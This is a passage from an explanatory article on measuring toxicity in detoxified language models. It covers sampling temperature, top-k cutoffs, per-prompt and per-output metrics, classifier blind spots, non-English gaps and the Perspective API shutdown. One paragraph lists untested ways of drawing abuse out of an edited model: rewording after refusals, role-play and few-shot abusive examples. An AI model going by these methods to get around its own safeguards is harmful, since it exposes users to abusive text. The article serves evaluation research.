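The sampling settings also affect the toxicity scores. Before the softmax, the program can divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A lower temperature raises the probability of the most likely tokens, and a higher one raises the probability of unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

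A simplified model treats a whole reply as one choice between a polite token and an abusive one. The abusive token has a probability of 4.8 percent before the edit and 0.8 percent after it, like the rates for GPT-2 Large in the 2022 experiment. Dividing the logits by a temperature T raises the odds between the two tokens to the power 1/T.

| Temperature | Abusive token, original model | Abusive token, edited model | Reduction |
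|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.007% | 39-fold |
| 1.0 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 6-fold |
| 1.5 | 12.0% | 3.9% | 3-fold |

Every row uses the same edit. A developer who tests at temperature 1 and then lets users raise it to 1.5 would get back most of the original toxicity rate. Real replies involve many tokens, so the exact figures won't carry over, but the sixfold reduction in the headline result applies only to one setting.

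Zhang and colleagues' limit of 50 candidate tokens also affects the toxicity scores. If a slur was the 45th most likely token before the edit and the 60th after it, it disappears from the outputs, although its probability may have dropped only slightly. Without the limit, the model would still write it occasionally.

### From an average rate to the worst of 25

If outputs are independent, a toxic generation rate of 0.8 percent still leaves an 18 percent chance of at least one toxic output in 25. That chance is 40 percent at the 2.0 percent rate that Zhang and colleagues measured after negating full fine-tuning, and 2.5 percent at the 0.1 percent rate they measured for their negated LoRA adapter.

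*Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites the training text instead of subtracting weights, reports that the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation is toxic. If each prompt gets the usual 25 continuations and all prompts are equally likely to produce toxic text, about 2.2 percent of outputs were toxic before detoxification and 0.8 percent after. A paper could therefore correctly describe the detoxified model as 18 percent or 0.8 percent toxic, depending on whether it counts prompts or outputs.

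The conversion only works if all prompts are equally risky, and real prompts aren't. Take a hundred prompts with an average rate of 0.8 percent. If every prompt has that rate, about 18 of them will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. If two prompts have a rate of 40 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is the same, but only those two will. So neither the average rate nor the number of prompts that produce toxic text can be calculated from the other, and a rate from a single prompt can't show how the risk is spread across prompts.

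Expected maximum toxicity averages the highest score for each prompt, so it can also hide how often a model produces highly toxic text. Suppose one model's worst continuation scores 0.45 for every prompt, while another's scores 0.95 for 40 percent of the prompts and 0.05 for the rest. The second model looks slightly better, with an average of 0.41 against 0.45, but it's the only one that ever crosses a cutoff of 0.5.

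### What the tests leave out

Classifiers of this kind rely heavily on individual words, but text can be hostile without rude ones. Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to classify a comment as toxic if it contains swearing or insults, whatever the author's tone or intent. Perspective has the same weakness. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) tested the phrase "not an idiot" and got a toxicity score of 0.932. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. They cite a test on tweets by members of Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score against human judgments of incivility was 0.33. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.

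Subtraction could therefore leave a model that insults people without swearing and still gets excellent scores. In 2025, Lu and colleagues tested negated models on ToxiGen prompts that imply hostility, and plain negation helped only a little. But they scored the continuations with Detoxify, so their test has the same weakness. Scoring a reply without its prompt makes the problem worse. If a prompt asks whether some group of people is inferior and the model answers "Yes, of course", the reply contains no toxic words for a word-based classifier to detect.

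The original experiments used English prompts and English toxic text. Extending them to other languages would require a toxicity classifier that works in those languages, and researchers can't assume that existing ones do. Detoxify's multilingual variant covers seven languages, and Hindi isn't one of them. According to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A classifier that misses such words would rate almost any model as non-toxic in Hindi. The closest evidence on whether negation itself works across languages is the RESTA experiment on harmful answers, in which an English vector also helped in Vietnamese and Chinese, though less.

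The GPT-2 and Alpaca-LoRA papers also report no tests in which someone tries to get abuse out of the edited model. Such a person would change the wording after each refusal, ask the model to play a character, or put several abusive examples in the prompt. The "challenging" prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are hard, but they are halves of sentences from web pages, and nobody wrote them to defeat this edit.

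They also don't report what happens if someone fine-tunes the edited model, which matters for anyone who plans to release one for others to adapt.

Detoxification may also cause problems that toxicity scores don't measure, such as a poorer grasp of the dialects and identity groups whose language these classifiers over-flag.

### Repeating the old results

Ilharco and colleagues' results on RealToxicityPrompts depend on Jigsaw's Perspective, so other researchers won't be able to rerun the evaluation once the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

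An exact repeat was already impossible because Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective without announcing every update, and users can't call earlier versions, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The paper rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity test of HELM, a large benchmark for language models.

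That change is as large as many of the effects in the detoxification literature. If one team scored an unedited model in 2020 and another scored an edited model in 2023, the edited model could look half as toxic even if the two were equally toxic. The comparison within the 2022 task-vector paper should be more reliable, assuming all its models were scored at about the same time.

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so later researchers have a fixed reference for the old benchmarks. The archive has no scores for new text, including anything a newly edited model writes. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers whose weights anyone can download.

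The name "Detoxify" doesn't identify a single toxicity classifier. The "unbiased" weights changed in 2021 without a change of name, and Unitary warns on its page that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library. Readers can check a paper's toxic generation rate only if the paper states the variant, the version and the cutoff for counting text as toxic.

Publishing the models' outputs also helps, because later researchers can then score them with any classifier or read them. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs* could rescore older work only because earlier teams had released the text their models generated. For the GPT-2 experiments, this would mean publishing a thousand short passages per model.
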